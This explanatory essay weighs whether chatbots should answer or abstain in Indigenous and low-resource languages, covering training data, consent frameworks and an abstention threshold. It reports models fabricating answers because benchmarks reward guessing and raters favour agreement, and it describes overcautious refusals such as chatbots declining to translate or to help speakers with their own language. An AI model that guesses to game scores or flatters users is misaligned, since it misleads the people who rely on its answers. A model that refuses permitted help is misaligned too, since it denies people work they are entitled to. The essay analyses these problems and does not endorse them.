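# Should AI systems answer or abstain in Indigenous and low-resource languages?

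## The languages, the data and the ways a model can respond

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and will attempt answers in many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including languages that nobody at the company speaks. Speakers complain that the models get their language wrong or make up words, customs and stories. They also object that companies took their people's texts and recordings without asking, a complaint that correct output would not resolve.

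There are four main views of what a model should do: answer anyway, as it does in English; abstain when it is likely to be wrong; abstain until the language community consents; or leave the language to models that the community licenses.

### From web page to sentence

A language model is trained to predict text. The training software shows it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, grammar, style and many facts this way. It sees a Quechua dictionary only if the training text includes one.

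Most of that text comes from the web. Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk and publishes them, lists Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb and several other training sets as derived from its archive. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports English on 49.5% of sites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a tally of Common Crawl's 2026 figures, lists 122 language codes with under 0.1% of pages each. The 1.7 billion in its title is a rough figure, because the table gives speaker numbers for only seven of the 122.

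Before training, developers sort billions of web pages by language using a classifier, a small program that uses short runs of characters to assign each page a language label and a confidence score. To build *FineWeb2*, a public dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) took 96 Common Crawl snapshots, set aside the roughly 40% of documents in English, and ran the rest through GlotLID, a classifier with 1,880 labels. They then dropped low-confidence pages, near-duplicates and pages that failed tests of text quality. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no label, so the software either discards their pages or files them under another language.

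The resulting collection had 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 474 of them had more than 1,000 documents, and 203 had at least 10,000. In 70% of all the combinations, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Such a collection provides plenty of scripture for training a model but very little everyday conversation.

Sorting text by language goes wrong most often for small languages related to a large one. Suppose a crawl has ten million pages in a large language and one thousand in a smaller relative, and a classifier mistakes one in a thousand of the large language's pages for the smaller language. It misfiles 10,000 pages, so even if it finds all one thousand real pages, about 91% of the resulting collection is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report real cases above 90%, and roughly a third of their approximately 1,900 languages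 had contamination above 10%. To reduce it, they listed words common in one language and rare in the others, and discarded most pages that contained none of them. In a hand check of three languages, this raised precision by almost 30% for some. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set built around hard cases, includes another source of error, which is text in an unusual script, such as Hindi typed in Latin letters.

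For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had volunteers read samples of about 100 lines from each of 205 language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences. In mC4, a Google dataset, 93% of sentences were judged correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally, so the bad text was mostly in the small collections. The volunteers focused on the smallest languages, which makes the equal-weight figures look worse than a random sample would, but they were also told to be lenient.

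The classifiers are still weaker on web text than their scores on clean text suggest. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers to label the language of web text in 109 language varieties, then ran eight classifiers on it. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of lines given a language's label that are in that language with the share of that language's lines that received the label; 100 is perfect. On the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences, 93.0 on Bible verses and 68.6 on the new web text. Its true score on web text may well be lower, because the team used existing classifiers to find pages for the speakers to label, which left out text that none of those classifiers recognised.

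Large language models were worse than GlotLID at identifying languages. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025 and since replaced, scored nearly as well as GlotLID on 76 widely covered languages (91.8 against 93.5) but much worse on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested only recognition, but a model that cannot distinguish two related languages when reading seems likely to mix them when writing.

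A model learns a low-resource language from little text, some of it in the wrong language and much of the rest religious. Its grasp of the language is weak, but it can still write fluently because it always has a most probable next token and doesn't hesitate as a person with a small vocabulary would. Grammar and common words recur in every sentence, so even a small collection contains many examples of them, while the proper reply to an elder's greeting may appear once or never. The model can then produce a well-formed sentence with content borrowed from elsewhere, perhaps from a neighbouring language or an English idea of how a traditional greeting sounds. Fluent output that is false in this way is fabrication, which the technical literature mostly calls hallucination.

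*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues on statistical grounds that a model will generate some plausible false statements when nothing in its training data lets it distinguish them from true ones. Later stages of development fail to remove this tendency because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that training on people's ratings also contributes, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. For example, someone who asks for "the traditional greeting" has already assumed that there is one. The paper also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no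 language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input, though this doesn't establish how often models fabricate on the inputs people care about.

### Low-resource languages and Indigenous languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train models on, however many people speak it. An Indigenous language is the language of an Indigenous people. Many languages are both, which is probably why people use the terms almost interchangeably, but "Indigenous" refers to a people and its rights, not to the amount of data available.

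Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, a film industry and a literature some two thousand years old, but it makes up a small fraction of one per cent of the crawled web, and models handle it less well than English. Te reo Māori, the language of the Māori of Aotearoa New Zealand, has perhaps 200,000 speakers, and leading chatbots write it fluently. The argument is mostly about quality for Tamil and largely about permission for te reo Māori. Better output intensifies the argument about permission, because a model that writes good Māori learned it from Māori text. A low-resource language is not necessarily a dying one. Kalaallisut, or West Greenlandic, is Indigenous and short of digital text, yet most Greenlanders use it every day.

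People can disagree about which languages count as Indigenous or low-resource. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review of AI projects for language revival, covers Irish alongside Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, although Irish is the first official language of a sovereign state. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) raise questions about consent for the languages of formerly colonised peoples in general, which would include Tamil.

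Smart and colleagues also report that critics object to the phrase "low-resource" because it treats language as a raw material to extract. The phrase obscures why the text is missing. In many former colonies, English or French remained the language of courts, schools and offices, so people had fewer occasions to write widely spoken local languages. Some languages have no agreed written form. I suspect most engineers who use the phrase mean only that there isn't much data, and I use it in that sense here.

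### Five responses to one request

Suppose a learner tells a chatbot in English that her grandmother spoke a certain language, and asks for a traditional greeting in it. The model's training data included a few hundred pages in that language. The model can respond in five ways.

- It can answer. The learner gets a greeting, perhaps with a note on when to use it. If the greeting is wrong, nothing in the reply tells her so.
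- It can answer with a warning that the phrase may be wrong and that she should check it with a speaker. This is useful if the warning tracks the risk. A warning on every reply in the language tells her nothing about this particular greeting.
- It can answer in a dominant language, describing in English how speakers greet one another without producing the phrase. That avoids invented words, but an invented custom is just as false in English.
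- It can refer her to a community source, such as a dictionary, course or language centre that speakers run. This depends on there being one, and on the model getting its name right, since models fabricate references too.
- It can decline, with or without giving a reason.

Abstention means withholding all or part of an answer that the model could have generated. A flat refusal is full abstention, while a referral, or an English description that leaves out the requested phrase, is partial abstention. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. Partial abstention makes coverage hard to measure, because one tester might count the English description as an answer and another might not.

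### Three grounds for declining

A model might decline the learner's request because it lacks the knowledge. Testers can measure this gap in the model by having speakers check what it writes. Ideally, the model would be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. It could then abstain on the greetings it is unsure of and give the rest. More data can remove this reason for declining altogether, as can fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

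Whether consent is lacking depends on who gathered the data, who agreed to it and on what terms, not on how accurate or well calibrated the model is. Testing the model will not reveal a lack of consent, so somebody has to make a decision and give it to the developer in a form the developer can act on.

Whether a request is harmful depends on what the answer would let someone do. Unlike a greeting, instructions for making a poison are dangerous, and they are as dangerous in Tamil as in English. A model that withholds them is making a safety refusal.

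A learner who gets the reply "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the reason is ignorance, consent or safety. If the model lacks the knowledge, she should look for a better source. If the issue is consent, she should go to the community, which may be her own. If she takes the reply for a safety refusal, she may conclude that her grandmother's language has been classed as dangerous.

The grounds for abstaining can also overlap. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on the technologist Amber Craig, who works from Māori frameworks in which information is a living taonga (treasure) with its own mauri (life force), whakapapa (genealogy) and tapu (sacredness or restriction). In these frameworks, people steward information but do not own it. Some words may therefore be restricted even among speakers. A model asked for the words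 of a restricted ceremony might neither know them nor have consent to share them.

### The vocabulary of consent

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them and from them, including language data. The idea has roots in official statistics. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History*, a Canadian royal commission recommended a statistical clearinghouse under Aboriginal control in 1996. The phrase spread in the mid-2010s, and in 2016 First Nations leaders from across Canada endorsed a resolution recognising Indigenous data sovereignty as a cornerstone of nation rebuilding. Its advocates usually ground it in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which covers heritage and traditional knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data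 Governance* (2019) explicitly extended this to data, counting heritage embedded in languages as "Indigenous data".

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession, and is the data standard of the First Nations in Canada. In 1994 the federal government decided to leave First Nations people living on reserves out of three major population surveys. First Nations organisations responded with their own health survey, whose steering committee established the principles in 1998 as OCA; possession was added soon after. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Understanding OCAP®* defines the four terms. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as an individual owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of research and information management that affects the community. Access is the community's right to obtain its information wherever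 it is held, and to decide who else can. Possession is physical control of the data, which lets a community assert its ownership. This matters for language recordings because a university with the only tapes of a dead storyteller may agree that the community owns them but still decide who gets a copy. All First Nations own the principles collectively, and the Centre has been their steward since 2010 (First Nations Information Governance Centre, 2022). The principles are specific to First Nations, and other Indigenous peoples have their own standards.

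CARE, the international counterpart, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the principles on 8 November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's web page *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, and the alliance published them in September 2019. They respond to FAIR, an earlier set of open science principles under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The drafters objected that FAIR encourages sharing without addressing who holds power over whom. Under CARE, Indigenous peoples should benefit from their data and have authority over it, those who work with the data must show how its use supports self-determination, and Indigenous rights and wellbeing come first at every stage. One clause demands resources to generate more data grounded in Indigenous languages,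 so CARE is not a general refusal. The alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) adds that CARE is a minimum, that local standards such as OCAP take priority where they exist, and that the principles apply to data already collected as well as to new data. The principles therefore cover any model trained on old web crawls.

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, before the act, and with knowledge of what it involves. The idea comes from disputes over land. A 1989 convention of the International Labour Organization required "free and informed consent" before governments relocated Indigenous peoples, and the 2007 UN declaration used the full phrase for relocation, for laws that affect Indigenous peoples, and for the taking of cultural and spiritual property. CARE then included a right to such consent, both collective and individual, for the collection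 and use of data. The requirement is hard to apply to language models. The crawling has already happened, so consent can no longer come first, and a person who put a hymn on a website in 2009 could not have known what a chatbot would do with it. A storyteller may also agree when the community does not. A community licence is one way to put consent in writing. It is a set of terms, written by or for a language community, that limits who may use its data or models, and for what.

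### Reliable or not, authorised or not

A model's reliability in a language is a separate question from whether anyone with authority has agreed to its use. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the board for New Zealand Sign Language, asked both questions about AI tools that teach the language: "Have Deaf people themselves been involved? Are they using the right signs?" *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that Deaf advocates fear the consequences of errors in health care and in court. Because these are worries rather than test results, tools of this kind can be classed as unreliable only provisionally.

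New Zealand has examples of the other combinations too. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) describes a collaboration between Google and Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, on the pronunciation of place names. Experts can check a finite list of names, so reliability is much easier to achieve here than in open conversation. A leading chatbot writes fluent everyday Māori, but that fluency comes from the kind of data-gathering without consent that Craig criticises. *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reports a new partnership that aims to put tikanga, Māori custom and law, at the centre of AI. The partnership has Māori leadership, but its stated aims are not evidence of accuracy.

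| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Google Maps' pronunciation of Māori place names, developed with the Māori Language Commission | A leading chatbot's everyday written Māori, learned from web text without Māori consent |
| **Not reliable, or not yet shown to be** | Systems from the Māori-led partnership announced in August 2026 | AI tools that teach New Zealand Sign Language without Deaf involvement |

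## The case for answering

People who want models to answer in small languages mostly accept that the answers will contain mistakes. They compare an imperfect model with no service at all, because most of these languages have had none.

Natan Obed, president of Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents about 70,000 Inuit in Canada, called the addition of Inuktut to Google Translate "reconciliation in action" (Radio Canada International, *Inuktut becomes 1st Indigenous language spoken in Canada to be on Google*). Inuktut is a term for the Inuit dialects of Canada, Greenland and Alaska. Obed wanted the language to be easy to access, even for people who don't know it at all. Google admitted in its announcement that the tool "will still make many mistakes" but launched it anyway, as part of a plan to cover 1,000 languages with one model. Meta has gone further with a system that translates from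 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, with the aim of making translation software available for endangered languages (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026, *Omnilingual MT*).

Tanner and Kerry (2025) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* that keeping a language out of all digital tools denies its speakers useful translation and editing software. They also think some communities have good reasons to distrust large companies. The United Nations has declared 2022 to 2032 the International Decade of Indigenous Languages, which commits it to supporting endangered languages but not to a position on chatbots.

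Google and Meta can gain users from every language they add, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that speakers want the product.

### What speakers want

Hardly anyone has studied what speakers of small languages ask general chatbots. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six widely spoken languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. Most of the evidence on smaller languages is about translation.

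The best record of actual use comes from tetun.org, a volunteer-run translation service for Tetun, the most widely spoken language of Timor-Leste. Merx, Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Low-resource Machine Translation*, analysed 100,000 requests. About 71% were for translation into Tetun, mostly from English, and traffic peaked on evenings before school days, so most users were probably students doing homework. Weighted by length, 34% of the text touched on science and 24% on health. In the largest public collection of Tetun text, the figures were 3% and 12%, so a model trained on it would have little data on the subjects these users translated most.

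*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 811 people who between them spoke 70 of Indonesia's regional languages. They rated how important six technologies were for their language. Search scored highest. Digital assistants, the closest of the six to a chatbot, scored lowest, but still received 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Speakers of endangered languages rated all six higher than average. Speakers of the languages closest to extinction rated five of them lower, but only 17 such people took part. The team recruited online through its professional networks, which probably favoured educated people who already liked technology.

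The closest study of chatbots themselves, *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), observed only 42 university students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, where people commonly use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). While 83% of the students preferred Papiamentu with friends, 67% preferred English with AI, though English is the main home language of under 4% of people in Curaçao. When the conversation moved from university life to local food and culture, the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 15% to 24%, but with so few students, that rise could be due to chance. One student who wrote in Papiamentu and got a reply in Spanish typed "Speak Papiamentu!"

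Usage logs from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot show the same tilt towards English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations from 2024 and found African languages almost entirely absent. Speakers may not want to use these languages with a machine, but it seems more likely that many tried and gave up. Languages other than English saw little use until models scored about 65% on a multilingual knowledge test, and above that level use rose with the score. In *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), Mongolian students reported switching to English or another language when answers in that language seemed more complete or reliable. Daepp and Slaughter's data can't establish the cause, and models have improved a lot since 2024.

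### Exclusion from a service that others have

If a chatbot helps an English-speaking student with chemistry but refuses a Tetun-speaking one, the second student is worse off for reasons she didn't choose. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this disadvantage across 147 economies. In countries whose main language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age removed most of that gap but left about two percentage points, equal to a fifth of the low-resource countries' usage.

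That estimate is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the team's four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero. The method also labels each country by its dominant language, so Bolivia counts as high-resource and the method misses any exclusion of its Quechua and Aymara speakers. The true disadvantage for Indigenous minorities could be much larger than a fifth, but country-level data can't show whether it is.

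Bad output is also a poor substitute for the service that English speakers get. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), from an earlier Meta translation project, reports interviews with 44 speakers of low-resource languages. Poor results were the main reason interviewees gave for using translation tools rarely or giving them up. A Bhojpuri speaker said that correcting a machine translation took longer than translating by hand, though another interviewee wanted something "reasonably usable", not perfection. Those who favour answering can reply that a speaker who finds a tool useless will stop using it, whereas a refusal makes that decision for her. This reply works when she can judge the output. A fluent speaker will notice a mangled sentence, but a learner won't, and either may miss a false fact in good prose.

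### Replying in English or Spanish

A model could answer a Quechua question in Spanish. This has a technical advantage, because the model then has to read Quechua but not write it, and models usually read a low-resource language better than they write it. Alastruey and colleagues found that general models could often interpret such languages but frequently failed to produce even a roughly correct translation into them.

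Replying in a dominant language works well enough for someone who reads Spanish comfortably and wants a fact, such as which form to file. The Mongolian students who switched languages made this choice for themselves. But it works badly for many of the people the exclusion argument concerns. Smart and colleagues point out that in many former colonies, most people may not speak the official European language. A default reply in that language serves those whom the schools already served best. Most Tetun requests were for translation into Tetun, so a chatbot that answered those students in English would leave them to do the translation themselves. A learner who wants a greeting in her grandmother's language would not get one either.

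Daepp and Slaughter warn against treating the gap as a lack of skill among users, since that implies people should learn a bigger language to use the technology. People who can read English may still not choose to use it, as the student in Curaçao made clear when the chatbot replied in Spanish.

The fallback also depends on the model having understood the question. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that their system raised the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400. That still leaves out most of the world's languages, and a user can't tell from a confident Spanish answer that the model misread the question. The model could restate the question before answering, so that a user who knows some Spanish can correct it. For a user who knows no Spanish, a rough reply in her own language alongside the Spanish one may be better than either alone, because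 she can take both to a relative who reads Spanish.

### Emergencies, clinics and courts

In April 2025 the US National Weather Service paused AI translation of its forecasts and warnings because a contract had lapsed. O'Malley (2025) reported in *National Weather Service no longer translating products* that experts feared people who don't speak English would miss life-saving warnings. Silver, of the University of California, Los Angeles, made the same case in *Language Access Is A Matter of Life and Death*. The agency renewed the contract after an uproar, according to the climate news site Grist.

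The protest suggests that people value machine translation of warnings despite its errors. It is weaker evidence about small languages, because only one of the five languages, Samoan, is small. The US Government Accountability Office lists the other four as Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and French.

The need is clearest where no interpreter is available. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024), which describes work with communities in Brazil, argues that people need translation out of their languages as well as into them, so that they can report crimes and request services. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 Indigenous activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas. The places where respondents hoped to use machine translation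 included hospitals and government offices.

A wrong answer can be worse than none, though. Someone who is falsely reassured about a feverish baby may stay at home when they might have walked to the clinic if they had got no reply. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested models on medical questions in English and Hausa, with two fluent Hausa speakers grading the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer scored 2 and an actively harmful one scored −1. Small models that a rural clinic could run on its own computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one frontier model tested (a model near the best then available) scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answer in either language.

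In Hausa, the argument for answering in emergencies looks strong for a frontier model but weak for the small models, which clinics with poor internet connections are the most likely to depend on. The test was small, with only 128 answers. Hausa also has tens of millions of speakers, and even the best model may do far worse in a language with ten thousand.

Those who favour answering can reply that the model needn't make the dangerous decision. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which the language model only picks out symptoms from a message, and rules that clinicians can edit determine whether the case is an emergency. The model can still misread a symptom, so the user should be able to confirm what it extracted. Translating messages into English first doesn't remove this risk. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency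 in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a model rated some situations as medium urgency in English but rated just over half of them as high after translation. Overrating urgency makes it harder for a dispatcher with many calls to decide which to handle first. For public warnings, fixed messages avoid much of the problem because a human can check each translation in advance. US wireless carriers must support such templates in English and 14 other languages from 2028.

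A chatbot can also mark its answer as uncertain and give the number of a clinic. This helps, but probably less than its advocates hope. In the Indonesian survey, 87% of respondents knew that tools such as digital assistants could be wrong, but only 46% regularly checked the answers. A warning also doesn't change how likely an answer is to be wrong or how much harm an error would do, and those determine whether the answer is worth the risk.

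### Uses and prestige

People can use their language more when their phones support it. If a phone works only in English, they search, write school essays and message landlords in English. They then write less in their own language, which leaves less text for training the next model. Several people interviewed for *No Language Left Behind* feared this kind of decline. One hoped that digital visibility would push local institutions to take native languages more seriously and spend more on teaching them. Mager and colleagues' respondents also expected translation software to raise their languages' status.

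These are hopes and expectations, not measurements of what happened after a company added a language. Technology may also come too late to help a language. Al Kautsar and colleagues describe the Beilel community in Indonesia, where five pairs of siblings barely understand the language and the community has turned down government offers to revitalise it.

Being present on a platform doesn't give a community control over it. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, compares data to land. He warns that without control of their data, Indigenous people "will be landless in the digital world, too" (quoted in IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Tanner and Kerry doubt whether communities that contribute recordings to Meta's translation programme will have access to the data collected. Smart and colleagues, several at Google, worry that adding languages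 can become "happy talk", which celebrates difference without changing who holds power.

The Inuktut case shows that a community can have some influence over a product without controlling it. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami advised Google on quality and helped it offer both Inuktut writing systems. Without that help, a Google engineer said, the company could have launched only in syllabics, which would have undercut the organisation's work on a common Roman spelling. But Google runs the product, and it began consulting only after establishing that its model could recognise Inuktut. Although Google wants to cover 1,000 languages, it won't answer in a language if the quality is too low. It left out Cree, which has over 86,000 speakers in Canada against roughly 40,000 for Inuktut, because it had too little Cree text to avoid "broken text or nonsense".

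### A speaker's own choice

A Quechua speaker who asks a chatbot to correct a letter she has written doesn't need permission from a ministry or language academy to use Quechua. A model that refused because no institution had approved would deny her help with her own words. One respondent to a survey by Mager and colleagues said, "No one has the right to restrict the spread of the language." About 77% of the 22 respondents said that their communities placed no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders. However, they spoke only for themselves, and the researchers recruited them online.

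Waiting for a community to agree delays help for speakers who want it. Tanner and Kerry describe a prototype writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, that prompted concerns about exposing the language and culture online. The project's leaders paused development until the community reached consensus, so any student who wanted the assistant for homework had to wait, whatever her own view of the risk.

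The letter-writer's wish to use the language doesn't settle what a company may do with other people's recordings. In Indonesia, 11% of respondents opposed using public text or audio to build tools for regional languages, and anyone who argues from individual choice has to count their choices too. Those who make that argument can reply that refusing the letter-writer returns nothing to the people whose text was copied, and that those people should take their complaint to the developer. That is fair, but once the copying is done, withholding approval of the product may be the only leverage a community has left.

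The argument for answering is strongest when the speaker supplies the words and wants help with them, and it weakens as the model supplies more. When Mager and colleagues asked what software should not translate, one respondent answered "Anything ceremonial" and another named sacred songs, such as a healer's.

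## The case for abstaining when the model is likely to be wrong

A learner who asks a model for a greeting in her grandmother's language can't tell whether the answer is wrong. People who favour abstention think the model should answer only when its chance of being right justifies the risk of an error she won't notice, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, proposed abstention as a remedy for gaps in models' knowledge across languages. Their ideal model abstains exactly when its answer would be wrong. No real model can predict its errors with certainty, so someone has to decide how confident it must be before it answers.

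### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and silence is worth 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, an answer earns on average p − (1 − p)c. This beats silence when it is above zero, which means that p must exceed (1 − p)c. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, so the model should answer when

p > c/(1 + c).

The threshold rises quickly as the penalty for an error increases. The last column of the table shows the total score of a model that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

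| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer if p is above | Score for 80 right and 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −300 |

Kalai and colleagues express the same rule the other way round: to make a model answer only above a confidence of t, charge it t/(1 − t) points for each error. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

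Abstaining can itself help or harm the user, which changes how confident the model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores v, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (c + v)/(1 + c). A referral to a good dictionary might be worth half as much as a right answer, and with c = 3 that raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.875. In an emergency, v can be negative. The two Hausa speakers who graded medical answers for *Safety That Does Not Transfer* disagreed about whether an evasive or garbled reply to an emergency counted as harmful, and the team eventually ruled that it did. If abstaining loses 10 points and a wrong answer loses 19, the model should answer when it is more than 45% sure, compared with 95% if abstaining scored zero.

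Applying the rule requires an estimate of p, which models often get wrong in low-resource languages. It also requires a value for c, which is a judgement about people's lives and can't be determined by testing the model. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the task and who is asking.

### Learners who cannot check

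The Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit that supports language revitalisation, illustrates why an error may do more harm in an endangered language. When ChatGPT says that "strawberry" contains two Rs, most English speakers see the mistake at once. But someone learning an ancestral language from a chatbot may have no speaker around to correct a made-up sentence, and may then use it for years and teach it to their children. The organisation adds that when a language has few learners, misinforming any of them can do immense damage.

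Pine (2026) also warns of disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers are alive, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a statement written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project. Both documents present the judgements of people who work in revitalisation, but they share an author, so they are not independent evidence. Neither includes an estimate of c.

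Experimental evidence suggests that people who don't know a language miss errors in translations from it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a Washington museum Spanish messages with English translations, some of them wrong. Visitors chose which of two pictures matched each message. In one message, a woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation said "write" instead of "stepped on", so it matched a picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct picture of a decorated floor. Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changed meanings. Those with none noticed neither, although other English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the team checked its materials.

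Many visitors without good Spanish relied on the translations because they couldn't assess them, not because they believed them. After each choice, the team told visitors whether they had picked the right picture, and learning that a translation had misled them made people reconsider using the tool. A learner with no speaker of the language nearby doesn't get that feedback. She can't judge by the model's tone either, since about three-quarters of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) expressed no uncertainty.

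Isolation also makes silence more harmful, though, because a learner with no speaker to correct her has no speaker to ask instead. So v falls as c rises. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 0.9, but if silence loses her 3 points, it drops to 0.6. For a greeting, silence probably does little harm. She knows no less than before and can keep looking, whereas a wrong phrase is hard to unlearn and she has no reason to suspect it.

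### Different thresholds for different tasks

Companies often make this decision for a whole language, as Google did when it left Cree out of its translator. Pine asks technology companies what they do to avoid releasing models that perform badly in Indigenous languages. Withholding a model altogether prevents its errors but applies one threshold to every request, even though p and c vary a great deal within a language. According to Sunaŵi, a wiki that grew out of a June 2026 workshop on AI and endangered languages, low-risk tools such as text-to-speech draw criticism meant for very different systems.

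A model is most likely to be right about everyday vocabulary, because common words recur throughout its training text. In a pilot test, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, found that chatbots invented Irish words when translating scientific and medical texts, but not when translating general news. A mistake about the word for "bread" also does little harm to someone who will hear the right word at dinner. Here c might be 1, or perhaps 3 for a learner on her own.

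For a document that the user can check, c may be lower still. Suppose a bilingual teacher asks for a draft of a school notice and will read it before sending it. If a bad sentence wastes a quarter of the time a good one saves, the threshold is only 0.2. Some errors take longer to fix than that, as the Bhojpuri speaker interviewed for *No Language Left Behind* found. The same notice is much riskier for a head teacher who can't read the language. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), English speakers in this position saw Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance and decided whether each was safe to pass to a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. A model could recommend a bilingual reviewer whenever its user can't read the output.

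Medical advice calls for a high threshold. One question in *Safety That Does Not Transfer* came from a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months and wants to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance, so a wrong "yes" could harm people who never used the chatbot. With c = 19, the model would have to be 95% sure to answer. The study was far too small to show whether even its best model reaches that level in Hausa.

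A model asked for a ceremonial text is likely to get it wrong, because much of the training text in small languages is Christian scripture, which won't help with a people's own rites. Abstaining only when the model is likely to be wrong also assumes that a correct answer is worth something. If the words are secret or sacred, reciting them correctly does harm too, and no level of confidence would justify an answer. This objection is about permission, and a more accurate model makes the problem worse because it is more likely to reproduce the real words.

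A model can also abstain on single words. Castilho and colleagues wanted to study invented words, so they told ChatGPT to translate everything except names, and told it to try again if it left a word in English. They dropped Copilot and Gemini from the study, partly because these often refused to translate.

*LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator that does the opposite for learners of Owens Valley Paiute, a critically endangered language of California. The language model breaks an English sentence into simple parts but never writes Paiute. Hand-written rules assemble the Paiute from a one-page vocabulary, leaving any missing word in English, in brackets. For "Birds will migrate", the learner gets the Paiute for "bird" and the future ending attached to "[migrate]", so she can see which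 part is missing. The program then translates the result back into English so she can see what it means. Its range is limited because it drops adjectives, adverbs and anything else that doesn't fit a simple sentence.

### The incentive to guess

Most AI tests give no credit for "I don't know", which amounts to setting c at zero. The threshold is then zero, and guessing always raises the expected score. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guesser scores 64 and the other model scores 60. If each error lost 3 points, the guesser would score −44. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

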